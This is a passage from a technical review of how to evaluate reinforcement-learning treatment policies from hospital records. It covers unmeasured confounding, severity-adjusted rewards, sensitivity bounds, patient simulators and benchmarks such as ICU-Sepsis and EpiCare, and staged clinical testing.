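Sicker patients get more treatment and also die more often, so a treatment can look harmful in the records even when it helps. Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation can adjust for differences in severity, but only using what the hospital recorded.

### What has to be true of the records

Records can show what another treatment would have done if three conditions hold. Zhao gives their usual names: positivity, sequential exchangeability and consistency.

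Positivity is the support requirement described in earlier sections. Researchers can check it by counting how often clinicians gave similar patients the treatments the policy recommends.

Sequential exchangeability, Murphy's condition of no unmeasured confounders, holds if the records contain every shared cause of treatment and outcome at every step. A complete record at admission is not enough if a nurse raises the dose twenty hours later because of something unrecorded that also affects the outcome.

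Consistency means that the recorded treatment is the one the patient received. Zhao points out that a database entry may record when a treatment was ordered rather than when it was given. If a clinician orders a vasopressor at 09:00 and the infusion starts at 10:30, the patient is recorded as being on the drug for ninety minutes before receiving it. Comparing orders with infusion records catches some of these errors.

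### Why no test can confirm that the record is complete

Suppose 400 patients have identical records. Clinicians gave a drug to 200 of them, and 80 died. Of the 200 untreated patients, 40 died. One explanation is that the drug doubles mortality. Another is that it does nothing, and clinicians gave it mostly to patients who looked ill:

| Appearance at the bedside | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
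|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked ill | 150 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Looked well | 50 | 5 | 150 | 15 |
| All patients | 200 | 80 (40%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |

Among patients who looked ill, half died whether or not they got the drug. Among those who looked well, a tenth did. But the database doesn't record how patients looked, so it contains only the bottom row, which is the same under both explanations. Any statistic calculated from the records will therefore be the same too. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know how the untreated patients would have done with the drug, which nobody observed.

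The check described earlier, which compares how well the full history and the encoded state predict treatment, can reveal a recorded confounder that the state has lost, but not one that was never recorded. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that clinicians have to judge whether the data include everything that guides their decisions.

### What intensive care leaves out of the chart

Intensive care records usually leave out some of the factors that affect both treatment and outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that clinicians rely on what they see and on conversations with patients, which are rarely recorded in a usable form. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so their chronic illnesses may be missing too. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay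 the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics. Because heart failure also worsens the outcome, early antibiotics can look more beneficial than they are.

Agreements to limit treatment are an especially misleading omission from the data. Suppose a patient's lactate reaches 9, and the family and the medical team agree to stop life support. A nurse turns off the vasopressor, and the patient dies. Without a record of the agreement, clinicians seem to have responded to a very high lactate by withdrawing the drug. A policy that imitates clinicians may learn to do the same for patients who still want full treatment. A policy that learns from outcomes may make the opposite mistake and overvalue continued treatment, because the data show a low dose followed by death.

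Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment is too common to ignore. A systematic review cited in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) found that the share of intensive-care deaths that followed it ranged from 0% to 84%. The AI Clinician team excluded patients whose treatment had apparently been withdrawn, but had to infer this from the records.

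### A policy that gave less as lactate rose

Ren and Liao tested two sepsis policies trained on MIMIC-III and presented the work at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026. One policy was an imitation model that predicts the clinicians' next doses from earlier measurements, earlier doses and a target outcome. The other used conservative Q-learning and did not take earlier doses as input. It also gave less weight to common treatment choices, on the theory that some of these reflect habit or withdrawal of care.

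The imitation model did better on the usual measures. Its doses were closer to the clinicians' (mean squared error 0.0098 versus 0.0742), and its value estimated by fitted Q-evaluation was higher (65.3 versus 63.4).

Ren and Liao then set each patient's lactate over 24 hours to each of 15 levels, from low to very high, and left all other measurements unchanged. Sepsis guidelines call for more resuscitation when lactate is high. The Q-learning policy's total treatment rose by about 10% across the range. The imitation model's total treatment fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered.

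This total combined fluid and vasopressor, so it doesn't show which of them the model reduced. Another test measured vasopressors alone. On MIMIC-IV, the imitation model gave less vasopressor when blood pressure fell along with a faster heart rate and rising lactate than when blood pressure fell by itself. A policy that does this should not be used to treat patients, whatever its estimated value.

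It is less certain that the model learned this from dying patients. Ren and Liao had no labels for goals of care, so they inferred the cause. They could test it by identifying patients with limits on treatment and retraining the model without them. Changing lactate alone creates combinations of measurements that may be rare in real patients, and the lactate result comes from one training run per model. The two models differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which feature of the second model prevented the problem. Ren and Liao describe their tests as a safety screen, which a policy can pass without improving outcomes.

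### The stroke registry study

Severity can distort the results even when the hospital recorded it. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry from 20 South Korean hospitals. The policy chose one of six treatment strategies in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

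Rhee first compared five families of algorithms on an earlier version of the cohort, using the same reward for all five. The families were conservative Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, behavioural cloning, and the Decision Transformer, which predicts treatments from a target outcome. None showed an improvement over clinicians. Rhee then used conservative Q-learning on 44,894 patients admitted after a 2018 change in guidelines. Rhee tried 14 rewards in all, eight of them preliminary.

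The standard reward was minus the disability score divided by 6, with an extra penalty for death and a small bonus for a very good recovery. Another version added a penalty if the patient deteriorated within 72 hours. The adjusted versions subtracted the disability, or the risk of deterioration, that a separate model had predicted from the patient's condition at baseline. Fitted Q-evaluation gave these differences between the learned policy and the clinicians:

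| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| With deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Expected disability subtracted, no deterioration penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Expected disability subtracted, deterioration penalty unadjusted | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Expected disability and deterioration both subtracted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
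| One-year disability | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
| One-year disability, expected disability subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

The gain of +0.0101 had a p-value of 0.0002, which many readers would take as strong evidence. With both adjustments, the gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.29). The one-year results, from 35,744 of the patients, followed the same pattern.

Even the unadjusted gain of +0.0101 was tiny, equivalent to about 0.06 points on the seven-level scale if all of it came from less disability. A study that relied on the learner's own Q-values, which were many times higher, could have reported a much larger improvement.

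### How prognosis gets into the reward

Leaving aside the extra penalty and bonus, a severely ill patient who is expected to end at 4 on the disability scale, and does, gets a reward of −4/6, or −0.67. A mildly ill patient who is expected to end at 1, and does, gets −1/6, or −0.17. Both did as well as expected, so the difference of 0.5 is due to prognosis. Subtracting the expected score from the actual score first gives both patients a reward of zero. If the severely ill patient instead ended at 3, the adjusted reward would be +0.17.

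Suppose the Q-function does not distinguish these two kinds of patients, and neither of two treatments has any effect. Of 50 patients who got treatment A, 40 were mild and 10 severe. Of 50 who got treatment B, 10 were mild and 40 severe. The average reward is −0.27 for A and −0.57 for B. Giving everyone A therefore appears to raise the average for all 100 patients from −0.42 to −0.27, although nobody would be better off. Subtracting the expected scores brings both treatments' averages to zero, which removes the apparent gain.

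If the Q-function had fully adjusted for severity, subtracting the expected score would have made no difference. That score depends only on the patient's baseline condition, and both policies treat the same patients, so it should cancel out when researchers compare the policies. The large change in Rhee's estimates therefore suggests that the adjustment was incomplete, even though the Q-function's 421 inputs included a great deal of information about severity.

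The three-month comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the adjustment, because the adjusted reward also dropped the extra penalty for death and the bonus for very good recovery. The one-year comparison isolates it better, because its two final rewards differ only in whether they subtract the average score of all patients or each patient's expected score. The gain still vanished in that comparison.

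The result of −0.0065 is harder to explain. It would mean that the learned policy was worse than the clinicians, but adjusting the deterioration penalty as well brought the estimate back above zero. An estimate is weak evidence about the treatment if its sign depends on which part of the reward a researcher adjusts.

### What subtracting the expected outcome can miss

Subtracting the expected outcome can also remove part of a real treatment effect. Suppose nearly all severe patients receive a drug that lowers their disability from 5 to 4. A model trained on their outcomes will predict 4, so subtracting its prediction hides the drug's benefit. To measure this loss, Rhee added known treatment effects to simulated outcomes and found that the adjustment removed 24% to 26% of the added effect. A separate calculation, based on how well baseline condition predicts treatment, put the loss at no more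 than 27%. Correcting for a 27% loss would raise the three-month gain from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, still less than 0.03 points of disability. This correction assumes that the treatment effect is similar in all patients.

Rhee presents the adjustment as a stress test and does not treat the adjusted gain as an estimate of the treatment effect. The study covers one registry of specialist hospitals that mostly follow the same guidelines, which leaves little room for improvement. Its two decisions were also nearly a single decision, because 98.3% of the patient features hardly changed between them.

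This adjustment would be harder for sepsis because a prediction made on admission misses everything that happens over the next dozen decisions. Updating the prediction at every step would bring in blood pressure and lactate values that already reflect the treatment, so subtracting the updated predictions would remove some of the benefit researchers want to measure. The adjustment also can't remove the effect of anything the hospital didn't record.

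### E-values

For unrecorded factors, researchers can ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. This is called sensitivity analysis. One common measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. If treated patients have RR times the risk of untreated ones, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example with 400 patients, mortality was twice as high among the treated, which gives an E-value of about 3.4. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 3.4 times as common among treated patients and raised mortality 3.4-fold. If either ratio were lower, the other would have to be higher. Looking ill was three times as common among treated patients and was associated with five times the mortality, which was enough to explain the whole difference.

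Recorded severity affected the stroke policy's gain of +0.0101 through the reward. The gain's E-value of 18.37 seems high enough to rule out almost any plausible confounder, but it doesn't address this problem because E-values concern factors missing from the analysis.

The E-value itself is also doubtful. A difference in policy value isn't a risk ratio, so Rhee converted it by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential, which turned a gain of 0.06 disability points into a risk ratio of about 9.4. Halving the standard error would raise the E-value to about 178 even if the gain stayed the same, so a high E-value mostly reflects a precise estimate. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives values that are too high.

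### Bounds on a policy's value

Another approach replaces the single estimate with a range. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, assume that hidden factors can multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most Γ. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding.

In the earlier example of 100 similar patients, 20 received a vasopressor and 15 of those 20 survived, so the estimated survival if everyone got the drug was 75%. The recorded odds of treatment were 1 to 4. At Γ = 2, a patient's true odds could be as low as 1 to 8 or as high as 1 to 2, a probability of 11% to 33%. If the 80 untreated patients had received the drug, they could then have died at anywhere from half to twice the rate of the treated patients, so survival if everyone got the drug would be between 55% and 85%.

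If 70% of the patients survived under the clinicians' policy, the apparent five-point gain is compatible with harm at Γ = 2. The lower bound falls to 70% at Γ = 1.25, so a fairly weak hidden factor would be enough to explain the whole gain. Reporting this break-even value lets clinicians judge whether such a factor is plausible.

### Small biases over many decisions

The range widens quickly when hidden factors affect every decision. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which treatment has no effect. Half the patients are robust and survive, and half are frail and die. Their Γ compares the odds of treatment for two patients with the same record. At Γ = 2, the robust patients might be treated 59% of the time at each step and the frail ones 41%.

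Patients treated at all 15 steps include about 181 robust patients for every frail one. Importance sampling would therefore estimate 99.5% survival for a policy of always treating, even with unlimited data, although the true figure is 50%. With five steps, the estimate would be 85%.

To get useful bounds, Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden factors affect only one decision. They tested their method on simulated sepsis patients, where the confounded decision was whether to give antibiotics on arrival and the true Γ was 5. Their bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler method could show this only up to 1.75. The assumption is reasonable when staff follow a protocol after the first decision, but not when they give vasopressors, because nurses adjust the dose for days while watching the patient.

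Kallus and Zhou allow hidden factors at every step but assume that past treatment doesn't influence them. A patient's attitude to intensive treatment might meet this assumption, but how the patient looks does not, because the last dose affects it.

In *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) make a similar assumption and calculate worst-case values for real sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with rewards of +1 for leaving the hospital and −1 for death. The standard method gave their learned policy a clearly positive value for most patients. At a limit of 2, the policy's worst-case average was slightly negative, so it could do more harm than good. They also trained a policy to have the best possible worst case, but at a limit of 3, even that policy had mostly negative values.

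Some of these worst-case values were below −1, which is impossible for any policy, so the bounds are probably too pessimistic. They still show that a little hidden confounding can overturn a favorable estimate. When Bruns-Smith and Zhou raised the limit from 1 to 2.5, the policy recommended both fluid and vasopressors for more than ten times as many patients, and it also recommended neither treatment for many more patients.

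Researchers can't determine the right limit from the records, but they can use recorded factors for comparison. They can leave lactate out of their model of the clinicians' decisions and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If the odds often change by a factor of two, it is hard to argue that everything a nurse sees at the bedside but doesn't record would change them by less. When the range is too wide to support a conclusion, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data that resolve the confounding. In intensive care, a hospital could start by recording agreed limits on treatment and the reason for each major change of dose.

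## What a simulator would check, and what can stand in for one

Sensitivity analysis can show how wrong an estimate might be. A trustworthy simulator would let researchers measure the actual error by running the policy on simulated patients and counting the deaths, but none exists for sepsis. The substitutes are patient models fitted to hospital records, test environments with known answers, and replays of individual hospital stays.

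### Four checks that need a simulator

A policy's early treatment decisions affect which conditions patients develop later. Suppose a sepsis policy gives less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians do. After a day, many of its patients will have had very little fluid and be on high vasopressor doses, a combination that is rare in the records. In a simulator, researchers could follow thousands of such patients to discharge or death. In the records, they can follow a patient only for as long as the clinicians' treatment matches what the policy recommends, which is rarely a whole stay. A study can at least report the point after which no recorded patient's treatment still matches the policy.

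Patient records also contain few examples of rare emergencies. A complication that strikes one patient in 2,000 would appear about nine times in 18,000 stays, and clinicians would have tried only a few treatments on those nine patients. A simulator could produce 10,000 such cases. Without one, researchers can make up measurements and see what the policy recommends, as Ren and Liao did when they raised their patients' lactate values. This shows which dose the policy would give, but not what the dose would do to the patient.

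Clinicians also avoid doses they know to be dangerous, so the records contain few examples of the harm those doses cause. In a simulator, researchers can test such doses and count their effects without hurting anyone. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, had language models set insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. The models sometimes did as well as reinforcement learning or better, but they also made unit errors and chose unsafe doses. In hospital records, probably no patient received an insulin dose ten times too high, so importance sampling could not evaluate one, and a fitted Q-function could return almost any number for it. Without a simulator, researchers can still set fixed dose limits from medical knowledge and have clinicians review the recommendations.

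Finally, a simulator gives the policy's true value, which researchers can compare with the off-policy estimate. This comparison exposed the harm of binning in the simulated insulin trial. With patient records, researchers can make it only for the clinicians' own policy.

### A model fitted to the same records

The most common substitute is to fit a model of the patient to the records and run the policy in it. Such a model has the same gaps and biases as the records. In the earlier example of a state with 800 mild and 200 severe patients, a model fitted to the records predicts 6.5% mortality if nobody gets the drug. Researchers could simulate a million untreated patients and report an interval of 6.45% to 6.55%, although the true figure is 16%.

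Testing the policy in a second model, fitted to other patients, corrects for lucky results in small groups. But clinicians in both sets of records gave the drug to sicker patients, so both models will make the drug look harmful. Records from another hospital usually have the same problem.

An independent check needs information that doesn't depend on clinicians' choices, such as results from physiological experiments or randomized trials. For example, researchers could simulate both arms of CLOVERS, a trial of restrictive fluids, in their patient model. A large predicted difference in mortality would be hard to reconcile with the trial, which found no significant difference. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because it would cover only the average effect of two strategies.

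### Why the AI Clinician's model got mortality right

Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician's transition table by simulating 2.5 million patients. Each started in a random initial state and moved through the table under the clinicians' policy until death or discharge. Predicted mortality was 22.47% and the average stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 22.5% and 14.42 steps in the data.

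This agreement follows almost entirely from arithmetic. At each step, the simulation multiplies the share of patients in state s who got treatment a by the share of those patients who then moved to state s′:

[N(s, a) / N(s)] × [N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)] = N(s, a, s′) / N(s)

Here N is the number of recorded steps of each kind. N(s, a) cancels, and summing over all treatments leaves the share of all patients in s who moved to s′. Simulated patients who start in the same mix of states as the real ones will therefore die as often and stay as long on average, whatever effect the treatments have. The small differences can come from random sampling and from the rare treatments the team had removed.

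Suppose 60 of 100 patients in a state got fluid and 30 of them recovered, while 40 got a vasopressor and 10 of them recovered. The model predicts a recovery rate of 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40% under the clinicians' policy, which matches the observed rate. If a programming error had swapped the names of the two treatments throughout the records, the model would still predict 40%, but it would rank the wrong treatment higher. The test can therefore catch some coding mistakes, but it can't show whether the model is right about any other policy.

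Gottesman and colleagues used a similar model, also with 750 clusters, to estimate a value of about 70 for a learned policy. Even a policy that saved everyone would score only about 50 if stays kept their usual length. Researchers can quickly calculate this upper limit for any study with a reward at the end of the stay. The model's estimate also varied much less between random splits of the data than the importance sampling estimates did, so a reader who judged the estimates by their spread would have put the most trust in the least believable one.

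### Does the model respond to treatment?

A model can predict patients' progress well while ignoring their treatment. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 networks on hourly data from 33,779 patients in MIMIC-IV and eICU. The networks predicted how SOFA and two other severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some received the patient's state, some received the coming doses of fluid and vasopressor, and some received both. In testing, the researchers also replaced the true doses with zeros or shuffled them among patients.

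The errors hardly changed between true, zero and shuffled doses, staying within 0.1 standard deviations of one another for SOFA and within 0.05 for the other two scores. Networks trained without the doses predicted about as well as those trained with them.

Treatment probably varied among similar patients, because Park and colleagues could not predict the doses well from the patient's state, especially for fluid. A lack of variation to learn from is therefore unlikely to be the reason. They suggest that the variation was too small to change outcomes measurably, or that their networks failed to use the doses. They describe the results as preliminary.

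This kind of test could also miss a worthwhile effect. Suppose half the patients, chosen regardless of their state, get a drug that improves their score by 0.3 standard deviations, and a model that includes the drug has a typical error of 1 standard deviation. Leaving the drug out raises the error only to √(1 + 0.3² × 0.25), or about 1.01. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fluid and vasopressors make no difference.

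A low prediction error is poor evidence that a patient model can compare policies. Before using any such model as a simulator, researchers should shuffle the doses it takes as input. If the predictions barely change, the model will give nearly every policy the same score.

### Learned world models

Some recent systems also train the policy inside the patient model, which researchers then call a world model. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) fits one to 21,233 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. A recurrent network summarizes each patient's history and predicts the next state, the reward and whether the stay continues. The policy trains first on real stays that the model extends by ten imagined steps, and then on imagined stretches of 15 steps. Training on imagined steps lets the policy try treatments that clinicians seldom chose.

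The main evidence for medDreamer's world model is that it reproduces recorded blood pressure, even when many measurements are missing. Clinicians chose the treatment in those records, so this again tests the model under the clinicians' policy. Under weighted importance sampling, medDreamer's learned policy scored 9.25 and the clinicians' policy 4.87, but conservative Q-learning, which needs no world model, scored 10.42. The medDreamer policy scored highest under two other variants of importance sampling, which weight each step separately.

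The team also estimated mortality from the relation between expected reward and mortality under the clinicians' treatment. The estimates were 14.25% for the learned policy and 23.44% for the clinicians. The difference is 9.19 points, but the paper reports 11.19. The 14.25% estimate also falls below its 95% interval, which starts at 14.6%. These may be minor errors, but they make the size of the gain hard to trust.

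Brady and Yeh (2026) tested the world model in *ALPACA* more strictly. The model predicts memory, brain volume and other measures in Alzheimer's disease from earlier visits and 17 classes of medication. They used data from 1,905 people and tested the model on those left out of training, giving it only each person's first visit and the medications that person went on to take. The model then predicted every later visit from its own earlier predictions, so errors could build up. The predicted changes did not differ significantly from the real ones.

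Still, the medications were the ones these people actually took. People usually start an Alzheimer's drug because their memory is failing, so a model could follow all of them accurately yet be wrong about what would happen without the drug. As a sensible safeguard against exploiting the model, ALPACA stops the simulation if any measurement moves more than three standard deviations from the training average. The limit applies to each measurement separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

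### Simulators built from physiology

Type 1 diabetes is the main exception to the lack of trustworthy simulators. The UVA/Padova simulator uses equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin. Insulin changes glucose levels within hours, and a sensor can measure them every few minutes, so wrong predictions show up quickly. Nobody has comparable equations linking a litre of fluid to survival 90 days later. Even for diabetes, the US regulator accepts the simulator only in place of animal studies, so a policy that does well in it can then go on to a trial in people.

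*DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines one simulator for diabetes, two for cancer and one for sepsis. The chemotherapy simulator uses equations for competition between tumor, normal and immune cells, and the one for combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy relies partly on data from mice. The sepsis simulator comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), by Oberst and Sontag, who based its probabilities on their own experience. In their simulator, a vasopressor restores low blood pressure with a probability of 0.7 in patients without diabetes and 0.5 in patients with it, and a patient dies when at least three of four vital signs are abnormal.

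DTR-Bench made these simulators more realistic by varying how patients respond to drugs, adding noise and hiding some measurements. The algorithms' performance fell by different amounts, and some failed to settle on a policy. Giving them the patient's history didn't consistently help. A good score shows that an algorithm can cope with these complications when it can freely try treatments on simulated patients, which is easier than learning from a fixed set of records.

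### Benchmarks built from patient records

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turned the AI Clinician's design into a public benchmark. It has 716 states and 25 treatments, and its transition probabilities were estimated by counting transitions in the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. If clinicians gave a treatment fewer than about 20 times in some state, the benchmark replaces its effect with the average effect of the common treatments there. This prevents algorithms from exploiting treatments that look good by chance because they were rarely tried, but it also makes a reckless dose no worse than a random choice among the common treatments.

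As a result, choosing treatments at random saves 78% of simulated patients, the same as the clinicians' policy. The best possible policy saves 88%. Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from these figures, since the benchmark is meant to test how well algorithms learn. Deep Q-learning reached 86%, but it could try any treatment and needed about 240,000 simulated patients, roughly 14 times the number of real patients used to build the benchmark.

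In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate model to each of 770 patients from MIMIC-III. Each model combines simplified physiological equations with a neural network that corrects them. With fixed decision times, policies trained on a patient's own model led to an average SOFA score of 6.4, versus 8.0 for policies trained on a model of the whole population.

If the models are right, this comparison shows how much tailoring a policy to the individual patient could improve it. But fitting a model to one patient requires data from the whole stay, which clinicians don't have on admission, and MedGym treats these policies as an ideal reference. Each patient received only one course of treatment, so the predicted effect of any other course depends on the equations and the network's extrapolation. The policies are then tested on the same models.

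### EpiCare and the reliability of off-policy estimates

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) avoids the question of realism by using invented diseases. A random generator sets each disease's hidden stages, the symptoms they cause and the effects of 16 treatments. Because the researchers know every probability, they can run any policy and compare its true value with the off-policy estimate.

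They generated eight diseases and simulated a trial for each, with 131,072 patients who received treatments at random, with better treatments more likely to be chosen. They then trained several algorithms on the results. Conservative Q-learning did best. Implicit Q-learning and ordinary deep Q-learning also beat a simulated clinician who knew how well each treatment works on average but not the patient's disease stage.

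These gains required a lot of data. No algorithm beat the simulated clinician in trials with fewer than 2,048 patients, which is close to the 2,876 in the largest real trial of this type. With fewer than 256 patients, ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than random treatment.

The source of the data also mattered. For one disease, Hargrave and colleagues trained the same algorithms on records from the simulated clinician instead of the trial:

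| Algorithm | Value after training on trial data | Value after training on clinician data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 24.4 | 41.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 76.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 77.0 | −59.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79.4 | 54.3 |

Hospital records are more like the second case. In that case, conservative Q-learning still beat the simulated clinician, but implicit Q-learning did not, and ordinary deep Q-learning failed badly. Because the true values are known, this strongly supports staying close to the data.

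The off-policy estimates used another 131,072 patients per disease from the randomized trials. The next table gives their typical errors, in the same units as the values above:

| Estimator | Imitation | Implicit Q-learning | Ordinary deep Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
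| Weighted, step by step | 6.7 | 30.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Regression on outcomes | 12.3 | 46.9 | 93.5 | 106.4 |

The estimates were reasonably accurate only for imitation and one other method that stayed very close to the treatment in the data. For the three Q-learning methods, even the best estimator was off by more than 10 points. These methods' true values differed by only about three points on the disease in the first table, so an error that large could easily put the wrong policy first.

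Tang and Wiens got better results with fitted Q-evaluation, which EpiCare did not include, but they measured how well it ranks policies rather than how accurate its values are. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they support using fitted Q-evaluation to rank policies without relying on its values.

### How much a benchmark result is worth

Hargrave and colleagues expect real medicine to be harder than EpiCare, so they treat their results as an upper limit on how well these methods can work in practice. This is convincing for the off-policy estimates, because the simulated trials had far more patients than a typical hospital dataset and the clinicians in them had no hidden reasons for their choices. An importance sampling estimate that fails under those conditions is unlikely to work on 4,000 test patients whose treatment depended on things nobody recorded.

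The argument is weaker for the learning algorithms. An invented disease can be harder than a real one in some ways, for example if its stages cause nearly identical symptoms. Hargrave and colleagues acknowledge that other settings could give better results. A benchmark failure is most informative when the hospital records share its cause, such as too few patients or too little variation in treatment.

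Success in a simulator is less informative, because the designers decide what can go wrong. An algorithm can't fail in ICU-Sepsis by giving a rare and lethal dose, or in EpiCare because a nurse saw something that was never recorded in the chart. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) uses EpiCare and calls it "a simulator rather than a substitute for clinical validation".

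The benchmark's main advantage is also unavailable with real patients. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a method on both EpiCare and sepsis records from MIMIC-III. For the sepsis records, it estimates the policy's value with weighted importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator. Tests on EpiCare had already shown that weighted importance sampling is unreliable for policies that depart from the data.

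Benchmarks are probably most useful before a study begins. Hargrave and colleagues suggest setting the benchmark's number of treatments, cure rates and number of decisions per patient to resemble the disease of interest. Researchers can then see roughly how many patients an algorithm needs. If it needs 50,000 in the benchmark and the hospital has records for 5,000, they have good reason to ask a simpler question, such as when to start one drug.

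### Replaying a single patient

Oberst and Sontag proposed a method for estimating what would have happened to an individual recorded patient under the new policy, instead of the average outcome across patients. An ordinary simulation would give the patient a new random course, but their counterfactual replay keeps the randomness consistent with what was recorded. Suppose the model gives a vasopressor a 70% chance of restoring blood pressure, but the drug failed in this patient. The method works out which random draws are compatible with that failure and reuses them when it replays the stay with other treatments.

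Clinicians can then read the charts of the patients with the largest predicted benefit, such as those who died in reality but survive in the replay. The policy's average value would not identify these patients. If a chart shows that the family had agreed to stop treatment, or that the patient had a condition the model leaves out, the predicted benefit is probably false.

The replay depends on an assumption that no data can test. Suppose a very large randomized trial finds that 40% of patients die without a drug and 30% die with it, and we want to know whether the drug would have saved a patient who went untreated and died. If the drug never kills anyone who would otherwise live, then in every 100 patients it saves 10 of the 40 who would otherwise die, so the chance is 25%. But the drug might save all 40 and kill 30 of the other 60, which would make the chance 100%. We can't tell from the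 trial which is true, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the drug.

Oberst and Sontag's method rules out the second explanation. It assumes that if a patient survived without the drug, and the drug makes survival relatively more likely, the patient would also have survived with it. This gives 25% in the example. The assumption is plausible for many treatments but doubtful for one that helps some patients and harms others, as fluid may do in sepsis. The replay also uses transition probabilities from the records, so any confounding in them carries over. Survival in the replay is a good reason to read a patient's chart, but it is not evidence that the policy would have saved the patient.

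## Testing with clinicians and patients before use

Evidence from records and simulators leaves out the clinician who has to decide whether to follow the advice and the patient who receives the treatment. Zhao's "evidence ladder" has six rungs: formulating the problem, asking whether the records can support the comparison, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study, and monitoring after launch. Between replaying old records and running a controlled trial, Zhao suggests testing on data from other hospitals, silent running and limited advice, as far as the risk permits. With expert review of single patients added at the start, the order is as follows:

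| Stage | What it can reveal for the first time | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read recommendations for single patients | Advice that is plainly dangerous | Whether sensible-looking advice helps |
| Records from other hospitals | Dependence on one hospital's habits | How patients fare once the policy changes their treatment |
| Silent running beside real care | Data that arrive late or not at all | How clinicians respond to the advice |
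| Advice that clinicians may refuse | What clinicians do with good and bad advice | Whether patients do better because of it |
| Randomized trial | The effect on patients | Whether the effect lasts and holds elsewhere |
| Monitoring after launch | Rare harms and gradual changes | What would have happened without the system |

From the fourth stage on, researchers test the policy together with how clinicians use it. Clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the treatment a patient receives depends on both. Clinicians who follow a good policy at the wrong moments can harm patients, while even a mediocre policy may help if it leads them to reconsider a decision.

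### Expert review and agreement with clinicians

RL-DITR, an insulin dosing system, has gone through most of these stages. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The policy learned partly by trying doses in a model fitted to those records and partly by imitating clinicians' doses.

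In the first test, the system and 15 physicians proposed doses for the same 40 patients, and an expert panel set the reference dose. The system's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with four to seven years of experience, and 0.95 for senior physicians. For another 45 patients, three experts compared the system's plans with those of the treating physicians. They preferred the system's plan 64% of the time, and 66% when they repeated the exercise at least two weeks later.

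Such reviews can catch errors that an average hides. A clinician would have questioned the AI Clinician's advice to give almost another litre to patients who had already accumulated 20 litres of excess fluid. But the panel can only judge whether a plan looks right to its members, so if they share a mistaken habit, they will give high marks to a policy that has the same habit.

Agreement with the recorded treatment is even weaker evidence. The RL-DITR paper's abstract reports an average difference of 1.10 units from the clinicians' actual doses, which measures imitation, though the abstract presents it as superior "optimization". A policy that copied the clinicians perfectly would score zero without improving treatment, and any policy that does better than they do must sometimes disagree with them.

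High agreement can also come from treatments that clinicians rarely give. In the AI Clinician's data, clinicians gave no vasopressor in 83% of steps, so a policy of never giving one would agree with them 83% of the time but be wrong about every patient who needed the drug. Very low agreement is more informative because it means the records contain hardly any patients treated as the policy recommends.

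### Lower mortality where treatment matched the policy

Many studies report that patients did better when their treatment happened to match what the policy would have recommended. For example, the editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* describes a policy by Su and colleagues that recommends fluid volumes. Mortality was lowest among patients who received close to the recommended volume, but the editorial adds that the policy's usefulness remains limited without prospective tests.

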